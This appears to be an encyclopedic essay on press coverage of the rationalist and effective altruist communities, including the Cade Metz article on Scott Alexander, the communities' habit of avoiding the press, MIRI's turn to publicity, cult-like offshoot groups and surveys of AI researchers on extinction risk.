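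But in *Still Alive*, the post that marked his return on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander conceded that he didn't have particularly strong arguments about the threats or his job. Anonymity had made him feel safe and comfortable, but it "probably wasn't literally necessary to keep me alive." He still argued that the *Times* should have to show why the public needed his name before printing it, rather than assume it could print it unless he proved that this would hurt him.

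Metz's five-minute search for Alexander's surname is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he started from the blog. A patient would have only the surname to search for, and might never find the blog unless a famous newspaper had printed the two together. One reader of ZMD's interview made roughly this point. Alexander admitted he had been careless about almost everything except keeping patients and employers from finding him immediately.

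The rule was also less firm than Metz suggested. Four *Times* journalists wrote to Alexander to explain it, and each gave a different version. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* pointed out that the newspaper had recently honoured similar requests, and the *New Yorker* had managed without the name. So Alexander had the better argument, but his tactics are harder to defend. He gave the newspaper hardly any warning before deleting the blog, and he sent his readers to the work inbox of a single editor, who got hundreds or perhaps thousands of emails. He later apologised for both.

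### The article beside the blog

Alexander published his surname himself before the article came out, and the argument moved on to whether the article was accurate. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* complained that people were arguing about half a dozen separate questions as if they were one.

Metz presented the blog as a way to understand how Silicon Valley thinks and reported that its openness had attracted people from the far right. He wrote that Alexander's roundabout style "left many wondering what he really believed." He revealed that in 2013, after TechCrunch linked neoreactionaries to the rationalists, the investor Balaji Srinivasan emailed Curtis Yarvin about how to respond. According to Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021), Srinivasan proposed setting Yarvin's followers on reporters. Boing Boing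 thought this proposal was the real news and that the *Times* had buried it by trying to tell two stories at once.

One of Metz's own sources wrote a detailed reply. Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, summed up the thesis as the idea that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He found no false statements in the article, but thought its choice of words and its omissions kept hinting at bad motives. Three of the disputed passages can be set beside what Alexander or the source said:

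| Subject | In the *Times* | In the original |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Murray | Alexander "aligned himself with" Murray, whom the article introduced by his claim that race and IQ are linked | Alexander agreed with Murray about poverty: "His solution is a basic income guarantee, and I guess that's mine too" |
| Feminists | Alexander described some of them as "something close to Voldemort" | He wrote this in 2014 about a specific group he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal; by 2017 he had crossed it out |
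| Kelsey Piper | She felt that discussing both critics and supporters "could be unfair" | She says she suggested ways to check whether the blog really led readers to the far right |

The passage about Murray, a political scientist who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about intelligence and class, caused the most anger. Alexander's May 2016 post was about why people are poor. In it, he called Murray the only public figure he could think of in his own quadrant of opinion, and said they both doubted that a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky could learn to code. Assistant Village Idiot (2016), a blog that quoted the paragraph that same month, has the same wording as the version Alexander used in his defence, so he didn't change it afterward.

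The paragraph doesn't mention race. Metz's next sentence said that in another post Alexander had pointed out Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people." Both sentences are accurate, but together they suggest that Alexander had endorsed Murray's view of race, and neither fact supports that. When ZMD put this to him, Metz answered, "It's also true that what I wrote was true." He added that Alexander and the community often discussed such subjects while "dancing around" them.

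In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander said he had agreed with Murray only on an "unrelated position", that telling poor people to learn to code is neither compassionate nor sufficient. This slightly understates their agreement. Alexander had written that neither he nor Murray "would dare reduce all class differences to heredity", which leaves room for heredity to explain some of them, and even Aaronson called the view "hereditarian leftism". In a MetaFilter discussion of the post, *Three views of poverty* (2016), a reader was already saying that Alexander should admit to being a neoreactionary. With one more sentence, Metz could have reported that Alexander shared Murray's interest in heredity and class, and that he wanted to give poor people money.

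The line about Voldemort was accurate as printed, because "some feminists" can mean a particular group. A reporter doesn't have to ignore a sentence just because its author regrets it. But Metz had more than 1,500 other posts to choose from, and he chose one that Alexander had asked people to stop quoting.

Piper, a journalist herself, told ZMD that she had been discussing whether the blog was a gateway to right-wing extremism. She suggested that Metz look at its annual reader survey, or at traffic to right-wing sites. In the article, Metz described this as a demand that he "somehow prove statistically which side was right." He says that he checked everything with her beforehand and that she objected only after publication. Even so, readers got the impression that she didn't want critics heard, when she had proposed a way to test the article's main claim.

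Some of the complaints were wrong. Aaronson said that when Alexander included the philosopher Nick Land's blog in his list of recommendations, Land was known mainly for strange writing about AI and hadn't yet become a neoreactionary. But Land published "The Dark Enlightenment", the essay that gave neoreaction its other name, in 2012, the year before Slate Star Codex began.

Whether the blog had much political influence is a separate question. Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* replied that the big technology companies had backed the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump. That was a good answer in February 2021, but several of the industry's best-known investors have supported Trump since. That doesn't mean a blog persuaded them. Alexander says he voted for Joe Biden and had met Peter Thiel once, at a party, where they exchanged about two sentences.

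### The 2014 email

Soon after the article appeared, Topher Brennan (not Ozy Brennan, who wrote about the community's cults) posted screenshots of an email Alexander had sent him in February 2014. *The Scott Alexander Email*, by segyges, reproduces the text with hostile notes. Alexander was explaining why he read neoreactionaries, and his first reason was that "HBD is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct." HBD stands for "human biodiversity", a name for claims that human populations differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. His first link led to a long post about the gap in intelligence between Black and white Americans. He asked Topher Brennan never to tell anyone and threatened, perhaps as a joke, "some sort of horrible revenge".

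The email weakens Alexander's defence. He had protested that the *Times* implied he shared Murray's offensive views on race, but seven years earlier he had privately said that something close to them was probably partly right. The email also gives some support to Metz's remark about readers wondering what he believed.

The email doesn't show that Alexander was secretly a neoreactionary. He wrote that becoming one would be "stupid", called neoreactionaries' output "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold", and said he was trying to talk them out of monarchy and feudalism. He also said he wanted to spread the good parts of their thought. The annotator insists that the email has only one plausible meaning, then speculates that Alexander blames Black students for bad modern poetry, which he never says. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Human biodiversity part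 4 Astral Codex Ten* stresses the garbage and calls the nuggets tiny, but human biodiversity was among the things Alexander listed as new and important.

In the reporter Eric Newcomer's *Weekend reading*, Topher Brennan calls the screenshots of the email "100% real" and Alexander declines to comment. Newcomer thought they confirmed that Metz had been right to look at the crowd the blog attracted. They do, and people who had dismissed the whole article as a smear should have changed their minds about part of it. But the email doesn't justify the passage about Murray, which implied a conclusion that its evidence didn't support. Metz told ZMD that the story had "a whole lot of reporting" behind it that didn't necessarily appear in print. If any of that reporting was as direct as the email, he should have used it instead of the Murray passage.

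### What each side learned

The article made the community look closed without calling it a cult. Its headline referred to a "safe space". Metz wrote that when he approached Alexander to discuss the blog, "it vanished". Aaronson thought this wording suited a con man better than a psychiatrist who had immediately explained himself in public. Metz also wrote that DeepMind's founders, like the rationalists, feared that AI might turn against humanity, and so felt they were "among the only ones" ready to build it safely. Aaronson, imagining how all this would strike an outsider, wrote of the rationalists' "weird, cultlike obsession" with Bayesian reasoning. In a 2026 *Harper's* article, quoted in a copy of Wikipedia's *Slate Star Codex* entry, Sam Kriss wrote that Alexander could probably start "a suicide cult" very easily, but was "almost comically gentle" in person.

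The reaction gave reporters reasons to believe the portrait. Thousands of people had tried to stop a newspaper from printing a fact, and some technology figures had campaigned to refuse it interviews. Srinivasan had sent Alexander ideas for dealing with journalists, and in January Alexander joked that they weren't usable "while the Geneva Convention remains in effect." The joke looked worse three weeks later, when the *Times* printed Srinivasan's old email. Newcomer took it as an example of how Alexander kept "certain toxic elements close" while claiming to keep his distance from them.

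In January, Alexander told readers that their conspiracy theories about the *Times* article were false and that it hadn't begun as an attack, but in February he called it retaliation. His January explanation was the better one. Once he deleted the blog, the newspaper's reporters may have assumed that he had something to hide, and they went to talk to people who disliked him. Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, called the article "terrible" but found Alexander's account of it too conspiratorial. Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People* (2021) went much further than Alexander. It cast the rationalists as the heirs of a Western liberal tradition that the *Times* had decided to abandon, a claim as sweeping as anything Metz wrote about them.

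Aaronson's experience probably did more to discourage cooperation, because he had cooperated fully. He spent many hours answering Metz's questions and urged other people to talk, some of whom were livid that he had passed on their email addresses. When the article came out, he listed fourteen complaints and said he had told Metz beforehand about every point it left out. He still promised to keep talking to journalists, including Metz. A commenter advised him to treat an interview like "talking to the police", and by 15 February, in a follow-up post, Aaronson (2021) was reconsidering the promise. He noted on the original post that his commenters had changed his mind.

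By 2024 some of ZMD's acquaintances thought it was fine to talk to journalists in general, but not to Metz, whom they called "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". Metz told ZMD that he had wanted an ordinary conversation from the start. He also found it ironic that people who believe everything should be open to discussion were telling him to stay away from race, and ZMD agreed. Refusing to talk to a reporter doesn't stop the story, and it leaves the reporter more dependent on the community's critics. Alexander had seen this happen in the summer of 2020. When Metz came to write about Lighthaven in 2025, its managers wouldn't let him in.

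## Press avoidance, media advice and the turn to publicity

In December 2022, Oliver Habryka, who would refuse the *New York Times* a tour of Lighthaven in 2025, wrote on the EA Forum that not talking to journalists was "a good and healthy community norm", like not smoking or not drinking too much. Many members agreed, and some organisations had been giving similar advice for years. Within a few months, though, MIRI was seeking press coverage.

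### The advice and who gave it

Yudkowsky distrusted the press before most of the coverage appeared. In a 2008 essay he recalled a reporter's "hatchet job" on him and called journalism "an example of unchecked power", because the reporter presents only one side. Other members had similar memories by 2012, when he took down the link to the *Observer* story. In *Article about LW*, the thread about that story, one member said a serious newspaper had written about them three times and got most of the information wrong. They felt lucky that it had misspelled their name once and left it out another time. A newcomer to LessWrong, however, said they had joined because they found the *Observer* story interesting.

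*Revisiting EA's media policy* (Arepo, 2022) describes the "fidelity model" that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) introduced in 2017. CEA argued that news reports often lack the nuance of effective altruist ideas, so members should usually avoid coverage unless they trust the outlet and know how to handle an interview.

CEA published guidance on handling media requests on 4 September 2019, after ten groups or individuals had consulted it about such requests that year. It said it was "very risky to accept media engagements unless you've had media training", and offered practice interviews. It also said that reporters were mostly trying to do an important job, and told members to consider what would happen if they said no, including whether the story would "go forward in a less informed way".

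A commenter added that members should never say that people sometimes think EA is a cult but it's not, because a reporter will find the line catchy and print it. The commenter had seen this happen in the subheading of a friendly article, and recommended describing the variety of opinions in the movement without mentioning the accusation. The guidance's author agreed, and explained that someone asked whether butter is blue should answer that it is white or yellow, then put up with an awkward pause if necessary.

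This helps avoid a bad headline, but a prepared answer about diversity sounds evasive when a reporter has a serious question about control or abuse. CEA followed the same principle for organisations. In spring 2022, *EA will likely get more attention soon* told members not to expect an EA organisation to say "No, X isn't true; actually Y is true." The 2019 commenter had cited psychological research suggesting that corrections can strengthen a false belief, but later studies found that this effect is uncommon.

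The advice became stricter after FTX collapsed in November 2022. CEA told the organisers of local groups to "politely decline" interviews for the time being. In *What to do if a reporter contacts you about FTX?* (2022), a member who had not answered a journalist's email asked what to do. Yudkowsky replied on 15 November that unless you know the reporter and have seen them cover your subject fairly, "Rule 1 is don't talk to reporters." He sometimes offered to explain things to reporters off the record, and said only one, a Pulitzer Prize winner, had ever accepted.

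Two days later Julia Wise of CEA wrote in *Media attention on EA (again)* that the usual advice still stood, and that any public comment about FTX could have legal implications. This was a good reason for caution, unrelated to the quality of journalism. A commenter with 25 years' experience of interviews went further, telling readers to record every conversation and ask to approve their quotations, and to refuse interviews if they were unwilling to do so.

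A CEA employee confirmed the following month that members were free to ignore the advice. But Arepo had heard of an organisation that failed to get money through CEA partly because it was too accommodating to the media. Arepo doesn't name the organisation. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought the post exaggerated CEA's influence over the rest of the movement.

### What happened to people who talked

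Habryka wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given an interview on a community-related subject in the past ten years regretted it, because journalists had twisted their words and given them no way to object. Another member, a woman in Seattle, recalled that in 2014 or 2015 three or four of them gave long interviews for an article about young philanthropists. The published version criticised young people for caring about poverty abroad instead of the opera. In Berlin, Dawn Drescher welcomed a journalist who seemed sincere and came to two meetups, she thinks, but then made fun of everyone in print.

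Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded a German organisation that recommends charities, had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years. He turned nobody down and considered every experience positive, including three television features. He mostly discussed giving to causes such as global poverty, which is easier to explain than extinction, and he thought German reporters asked more basic questions. Habryka conceded that he had probably heard more about the bad interviews than the good ones.

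People also judge the same article differently. The woman from Seattle thought she sounded stupid, but two other members who discussed the article thought it made the movement look fine. Katja Grace, the AI researcher whose dinner party appeared in the *New Yorker*, sees the press very differently from other members. She isn't sure why, but lists different expectations as one of several possible reasons. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she argues that "journalists are to be talked to as much as possible", preferably in a relaxed way and without an agenda. She has talked to perhaps hundreds of journalists and can remember about two cases that felt unfair. The *New Yorker* called her an "oversharer", which she considers accurate.

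Grace admits she doesn't know whether her approach is safe for anyone else. Reporters might treat her well because she is friendly to them, or because she has little to hide. An employee who could lose a job, or a former member with a painful story, takes a much bigger risk.

Headlines are a harder problem, because reporters seldom write their own. Nathan Young, a forecaster, refuses to give quotes to reporters who won't take responsibility for their headlines. In *Advice for journalists*, his 2024 LessWrong thread, some readers proposed a public list of trustworthy and untrustworthy reporters, with links so anyone could check the complaints. Another reader pointed out that strict rules on approving quotes would have stopped Kelsey Piper from publishing her conversation with Sam Bankman-Fried after FTX collapsed. The public had a strong interest in reading it, and many people in the community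 trusted Piper.

Todd also argued that keeping a low media profile might bring in nearly all the same recruits while making far fewer enemies. In most of the surveys he had seen, only about 5% of effective altruists had discovered the movement through the media, though that was how most of the public had heard of it. He may be right about recruitment, but a movement that wants to influence laws also depends on the opinion of people who will never join.

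### What silence cost

Arepo predicted the main drawback of press avoidance. If leaders can persuade supporters not to talk to reporters but can't influence opponents, a larger share of what reporters hear will come from opponents. Todd defended the cautious approach on most points but largely agreed on this one. He thought it was a "big shame" that longtermism had received so little positive coverage before MacAskill's 2022 book, since this let Torres drive the discussion. Another member recalled that the top Google result for "longtermism" in July 2022 was an article by Torres.

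The policy also concentrated attention on very few people. CEA heavily promoted MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord, and Arepo says that Bankman-Fried was one of the few other effective altruists the movement encouraged to talk to the media. Someone who had read about a dozen ordinary donors in the newspapers would have been less likely to think Bankman-Fried was typical.

The best-documented refusal took place at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, where people working on effective altruism projects could live cheaply. A reporter from *The Economist* wanted to write about it. Arepo remembers him as excited, but Holly Morgan, who was running retreats there, does not. The hotel was full, its owner was away, and she was exhausted. She also worried that publicity would attract freeloaders or make the movement "look more like a cult". She told the reporter not to come, but he came anyway, and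 residents turned him away at the door.

The published article reported that "None of the residents was keen to talk to The Economist." It said the hotel welcomed visitors partly to deter "cult-like tendencies", and quoted a neighbouring hotelier who called the residents "noisy fuckers". Arepo thinks the reporter used the complaint because the residents had given him nothing better. Morgan doesn't know whether he would have mocked them less or more if she had let him in. The neighbour had a point, and Morgan sent the local hotels cards apologising for the noise.

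Refusing interviews doesn't keep a community's conversations private. Effective altruists argued about FTX on a public forum, where *Forbes* found posts to quote. Several members therefore suggested answering reporters' questions in a public thread, which would give people time to think and make misquotation easy to prove. Habryka liked this idea better than interviews. He had commented publicly on FTX himself, and thought the one or two articles that quoted him did so fairly.

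### A feedback loop with one weak link

Members who want more openness describe a loop, in which bad coverage makes people stop talking and their silence makes the next story worse. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others:

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A story makes its subjects look foolish or sinister | The Berlin article; the *Times* article on Alexander | Documented, though readers disagree about how unfair the stories were |
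| People who would have talked stop | Drescher stopped talking to journalists; Aaronson reconsidered his promise to keep doing so | Documented for individuals; nobody has counted them |
| Reporters rely more on critics and eager talkers | Metz, refused a tour of Lighthaven, used Sonia Joseph's description | Documented in that case, inferred elsewhere |
| The next story is stranger or harsher | *The Economist* on the EA Hotel | Inferred |

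Emails in *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* offer some further support for the third step. On 20 August 2025, about two weeks after the Lighthaven article, ZMD wrote to Metz and copied Vassar, Taylor and a friend of theirs. Vassar had been the main voice in the *Harper's* article ten years earlier, long before most members learned to avoid Metz. The emails show who was willing to correspond with a *Times* reporter, but not how much he relied on them.

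The last step is the weakest. One effective altruist, Devin Kalish, observed that the worst articles about the movement "generally contain no interviews at all", but writers who have already made up their minds may not ask for any. Aaronson spent hours helping Metz and still did not get a friendly story. Another forum user, John Maxwell, half-jokingly suggested flipping a coin to decide each interview request and comparing the resulting articles. He was right that nobody had evidence of this kind.

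### MIRI asks for attention

Two days after *Time* published Yudkowsky's essay on shutting down AI development in March 2023, a forum post called *Keep Making AI Safety News* told the field's communicators to "say yes to any media coverage". It urged them to appear on cable news, in debates and on any outlet that would have them, because news cycles are short and the subject might not get another chance. This was nearly the opposite of what CEA had told group organisers four months earlier, although the post was addressing people who warn about AI, not ordinary members.

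MIRI made the change official in January 2024. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI had mostly aimed its outreach at technical people who might do useful research. Its staff were then surprised by how sensibly the public responded in 2023 to Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast Bankless and then to his essay in *Time*, which was the site's most visited page for a week. Politicians were also paying attention, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday was.

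MIRI's leaders had also lost hope that researchers would solve the technical problem in time, so persuading governments to halt development looked like the best remaining plan. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI would do better to give government scientists and company decision-makers stronger technical evidence than to offer the public philosophical arguments.

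Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, set out the new approach in a document dated 29 May 2024. She wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and not to waste credibility on sounding strange. She rejected the advice because other organisations already worked that way, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something weaker in public. She said MIRI would be "direct and blunt and honest", and accepted that people might discount its views or stop inviting it as a result.

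Duleba planned a new website and a short book for general readers, which people could turn to after hearing about MIRI in the news. A book avoids the problem that had worried members since 2012, because its authors control the wording and have room for the whole argument. She also wanted to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, who was short of time and energy. This would have made the "prophet" comparison harder to draw. But Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* calls that role "especially tough" to fill, and Yudkowsky still made the year's most prominent appearances, including one on PBS. The same staff ran a press office, answered journalists' background questions and put documentary makers in touch with spokespeople.

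### Whether the coverage improved

When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, most of the big reviewers had to discuss its argument, even when they disliked the book. Karpf and Adam Becker mocked it in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, but they mocked a claim about machines rather than somebody's living arrangements, which was an improvement on the 2012 *Observer* story.

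During the campaign, the book's publicist invited the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz to an event in Los Angeles. *I Hate Journalism's Culture Of Casual Calumny* quotes her newsletter as saying that she and a few other reporters had their places confirmed. The organisers then withdrew her invitation, and she called Yudkowsky and Soares "anti-AI grifters". A withdrawn invitation is annoying, but it isn't evidence that the two men are insincere. Yudkowsky had been giving the same warning about AI for about twenty years, mostly to small audiences.

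Lighthaven let some journalists in. In November 2024 Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, who host a *New York Times* podcast, attended a conference there called The Curve. Newton called Yudkowsky's session the most memorable and explained to listeners why Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build superintelligence. The two hosts had come to hear about AI, whereas Metz, whom Lighthaven turned away the following year, was writing about the community. A Transformer reporter later visited the training camp for influencers there and was free to describe the organisers' hope of building a network of celebrities to call on in a crisis.

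In 2026 Yudkowsky appeared in the documentary *The AI Doc*, talking calmly about the "abrupt extermination" of humanity. Reviewing it for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt objected that the film presents the most frightening predictions first, and reminded readers of his willingness to bomb data centres. She says the book wants governments to bomb laboratories suspected of developing AI, but she leaves out the international agreement that such attacks would enforce. Her complaint about the film's balance is still a fair criticism of a documentary, and it concerns what Yudkowsky says rather than how he lives.

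It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the decision to seek publicity. ChatGPT had made the subject urgent for editors, and Bourgon himself thought the public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been pivotal. Reporters would probably have explained the argument more often after 2023 even if MIRI had stayed quiet. The campaign was also about AI, so writers with questions about the community, such as how it handles complaints of abuse, still depended on former members and critics.

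Publicity also brought new accusations. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, but this doesn't show that the book caused the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of "sounding the alarm before building a broadly-appealing coalition" that could turn people's fear into political action.

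Reporters also began to ask who was paying for the publicity. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran a story about influencers who warn about AI and the people who fund them. Coefficient Giving, which had paid for much of the field's growth, declined to comment, and Jaan Tallinn didn't respond. The article then quoted David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, on the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

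## How well the cult portrayal holds up overall

"Doomer Industrial Complex", like "cult", is a judgement on a whole movement, and no single article or scandal can show whether it is fair. The general claim is easier to test in four parts:

- **Facts.** Did the events happen as the stories say?
- **Proportion.** How much of the community do they represent?
- **Cause.** Did the community's ideas or way of life bring them about?
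- **Forecast.** Is the belief about AI as eccentric as the stories make it sound?

A story can be accurate about the events it covers but misleading about the wider community. For example, an accurate account of a stabbing in Vallejo can give readers the wrong idea of who goes to LessWrong meetups.

### Facts and corrections

The big investigations mostly got their facts right. Some of the people and organisations that *Time* and Bloomberg wrote about later admitted part of what the women had described, and six people died in the Zizian case. Most of the clear errors are in quick or second-hand accounts, such as the tally of eight violent deaths or the claim that Roko's basilisk brought several people to the point of breakdown.

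No outlet appears to have retracted any of the major features or investigations. This is limited evidence of their accuracy, because most of the complaints were about emphasis and omission, which newspapers rarely correct the way they correct names and dates. For example, Cade Metz's two sentences about Charles Murray were each accurate on their own, so an editor had nothing to correct. Members of the community published most of the rebuttals on their own blogs and forums, where few of the original readers are likely to have seen them.

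### How many people were in these groups?

Nobody keeps a list of rationalists, and the number of people who answer the forum's census varies widely. *2022 Survey Results* reports 1,090 respondents in 2011, 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. The community can't have lost 98% of its members between 2016 and 2020, so the totals must partly reflect how well the organisers publicised the survey. A large total can also mislead. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander warned that he could prove only that 519 of that year's 1,090 respondents had ever posted on the site.

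Nearly half of the forum's 2022 respondents had also taken Alexander's reader survey, so adding the two groups together would count many people twice. Effective altruists are even harder to count. A comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* mentions more than 500 survey respondents who worked for the movement's organisations and 800 who were doing direct work. Those figures give a minimum for the committed core but don't show how many people only donate.

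The groups are small. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen but didn't say how many members each had, so most of the figures below are assumptions, and readers with better numbers can replace them.

| Group | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizians | 12 | 20 | Seven defendants, plus five dead or former associates named in the press |
| Leverage Research, 2011–2019 | 50 | 100 | Assumed, for everyone who worked there over eight years |
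| Black Lotus | 12 | 40 | One member ran a team of a dozen; the upper figure is a guess |
| Three other groups | 15 | 60 | Assumed, at 5 to 20 people each |
| Total | 89 | 220 | |

So between about 90 and 220 people passed through these groups in roughly fifteen years. What share of the community that is depends on who counts as a member:

- Anna Salamon spoke of "many hundreds" of people in the community around her. If that means 1,000, the share is 9% to 22%.
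- Of the 3,083 people who answered the 2016 census, it would be 3% to 7%.
- Of the 5,982 who answered the 2024 survey of Alexander's readers, it would be 1.5% to 4%.

The top range is probably too high, because it compares everyone who passed through the groups over fifteen years with the number of people around at one time, and because many of Leverage's staff worked in research groups that stayed fairly normal. The bottom range is also too high, since plenty of readers don't fill in surveys. If one in five readers filled them in, the range falls to between 0.3% and 0.7%. But none of these figures includes people who were abused outside such groups, as some of the women in the *Time* and Bloomberg articles were.

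The arithmetic is useful despite this uncertainty. The cult stories don't describe the situation of someone who reads the blog in Toronto, but a 22-year-old about to move into a Berkeley group house to help save the world should take even the low end of the first range seriously.

It is much harder to say whether the rate is unusual. Six groups among 1,000 people would be extraordinary for the general public. At that rate the Bay Area, with more than seven million residents, would have over 40,000. But most residents don't belong to anything as absorbing as the rationalist community, so a fair comparison would be with other movements whose young members move to an expensive city for a cause and live together, such as activist collectives or intense religious groups. No good figure exists for those movements, because a count would need a shared definition of a harmful group, a reliable membership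 total and equally close scrutiny of each movement.

The biggest difficulty in judging the portrayal is that rationalists' problems are easy to scrutinize, because they publish very long accounts of their own bad experiences on public forums, where reporters can find them. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". The Bay Area has also steadily produced cult-like groups since the 1960s. Such groups are probably more common among rationalists than in most hobbies or professions, but nobody knows how the rate compares with that of other all-consuming movements.

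### Brennan's explanation

Brennan's 2025 essay is the most serious attempt to explain why the groups formed. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with groups including Black Lotus, Leverage and the Zizians, and also talked to people who knew the community's early years. Most of the interviewees stressed that the beliefs themselves were the core of the problem. They said their groups didn't fit the view of many academics, who treat an abusive group's beliefs as secondary, a cover for threats, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader.

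At Leverage, for example, people practised "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was only briefly irritated with their partner could report not loving them and end the relationship. In Black Lotus, Brent Dill taught that men make nearly all their choices to get sex, and women to get resources for their children. Whenever an outsider did something, he attributed it to a selfish motive. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long afterwards to trust anybody.

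Neither of these doctrines is about AI, which weakens stories that blame fear of AI. In Brennan's account, home-made theories of the mind did much of the damage, and fear of AI added urgency. Many people who think AI may end the world can't get a job working on the problem. Some conclude that their depression or procrastination is keeping them from preventing human extinction, and they will then try almost anything to fix it, including ten-hour conversations about their psychology. The belief also made small things feel momentous. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said it gave people a story in which they mattered and doing weird things was justified.

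Two qualities that rationalists admire made matters worse. "Taking ideas seriously" means acting on all the implications of whatever convinces you, and "agency" means pursuing your goals even if you have to break rules. Brennan thinks both are valuable and credits them with the community's early warnings about Covid and AI, but thinks the combination is dangerous. A mistaken theory of psychology does far more harm when someone uses it to decide how to treat their housemates than when it stays in a blog post. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, told Brennan that rationalists who reject mainstream expertise often "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

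Isolation kept people from noticing that something was wrong. Leverage provided meals and transport and handled its researchers' mail. Its research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't check on the rest. The wider community added to the isolation by treating Leverage as disreputable, and its staff got tired of defending their employer at parties and went to fewer of them. Dill isolated people on purpose. If a follower objected to his behaviour, he would consult several others, then send whoever had agreed with him to talk to the objector.

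Several interviewees said the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult, and Brennan partly agrees. The essays suggest that anyone who learns the art of thinking will join a small elite that shapes humanity's future, which Brennan says is "not true". Some readers arrive wanting an authority who will perfect them and give them a part in the plan. They are disappointed to find ordinary people muddling through, and a smaller group with a more exciting offer can then recruit them.

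Brennan largely clears Yudkowsky of wanting to run a cult. He has stayed out of community-building, from the first group house to Lighthaven, and he discourages social isolation. He seldom tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. In these respects he doesn't much resemble the leader in a typical cult story. But his distance is only partly to his credit, because it left others to look after the vulnerable readers his essays attracted.

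The study has the usual limits of an insider's work. Brennan also withholds the names of the harmless groups for privacy, so nobody can check the count of half a dozen. Benton House provides a useful contrast, but there is no comparison with groups outside the community. The interviewees also tend to explain events by ideas, while former members of some other commune might blame similar experiences on practical problems such as rent.

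Brennan is least convincing on the Zizians. Brennan concedes that the group has no former members and that the essay's claims about its internal dynamics are speculative, but then says that its violence was "really actually because" of an obscure decision theory. The best evidence for this is Maximilian Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with Ziz LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had no obvious chance to coerce him. But Snyder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say the motive for the killing he is charged with was to silence a witness, which would explain it without decision theory.

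Even so, much of the essay goes against its author's interests, which makes it more believable. Its advice includes keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and having several friends who aren't rationalists. This advice would be unnecessary if the community had no problem. If Brennan is broadly right, a reporter can fairly write that the community's ideas contributed to what went wrong in these groups, but that is a much weaker claim than calling the community a cult.

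### Is the fear of AI still a fringe belief?

Early features presented fear of AI as a peculiarity of the people they described, and it was unusual at the time. Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), partly because many people still ignored the subject or regarded it as science fiction. But researchers were already less dismissive than the features implied. Katja Grace, who hosted the dinner party in the *New Yorker* article, has led four surveys of AI researchers. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), conducted in the year Jennifer Kahn's article came out, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction. Half of the respondents also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely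 to be right, so a reporter could still fairly have said that most experts doubted an important part of the rationalists' case.

The median answer to that question was still 5% seven years later, but many researchers put the danger higher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted more priority for safety research. By July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to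 understand or control it. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

Grace belongs to the social world that the cult stories describe, so it is reasonable to scrutinize her methods. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the extinction question was framed. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) made a similar complaint in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In 2024, they instead asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named an existential risk. Malicious use came first, at about 11%, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

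Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts gives a strong reply to the suspicion that worried people were more willing to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or something similar. Her 2023 survey also had a response rate of 15%, compared with the 7.6% that O'Donovan and colleagues report for theirs. Their figure includes everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 answers they analysed came from only about 4% of the people they invited.

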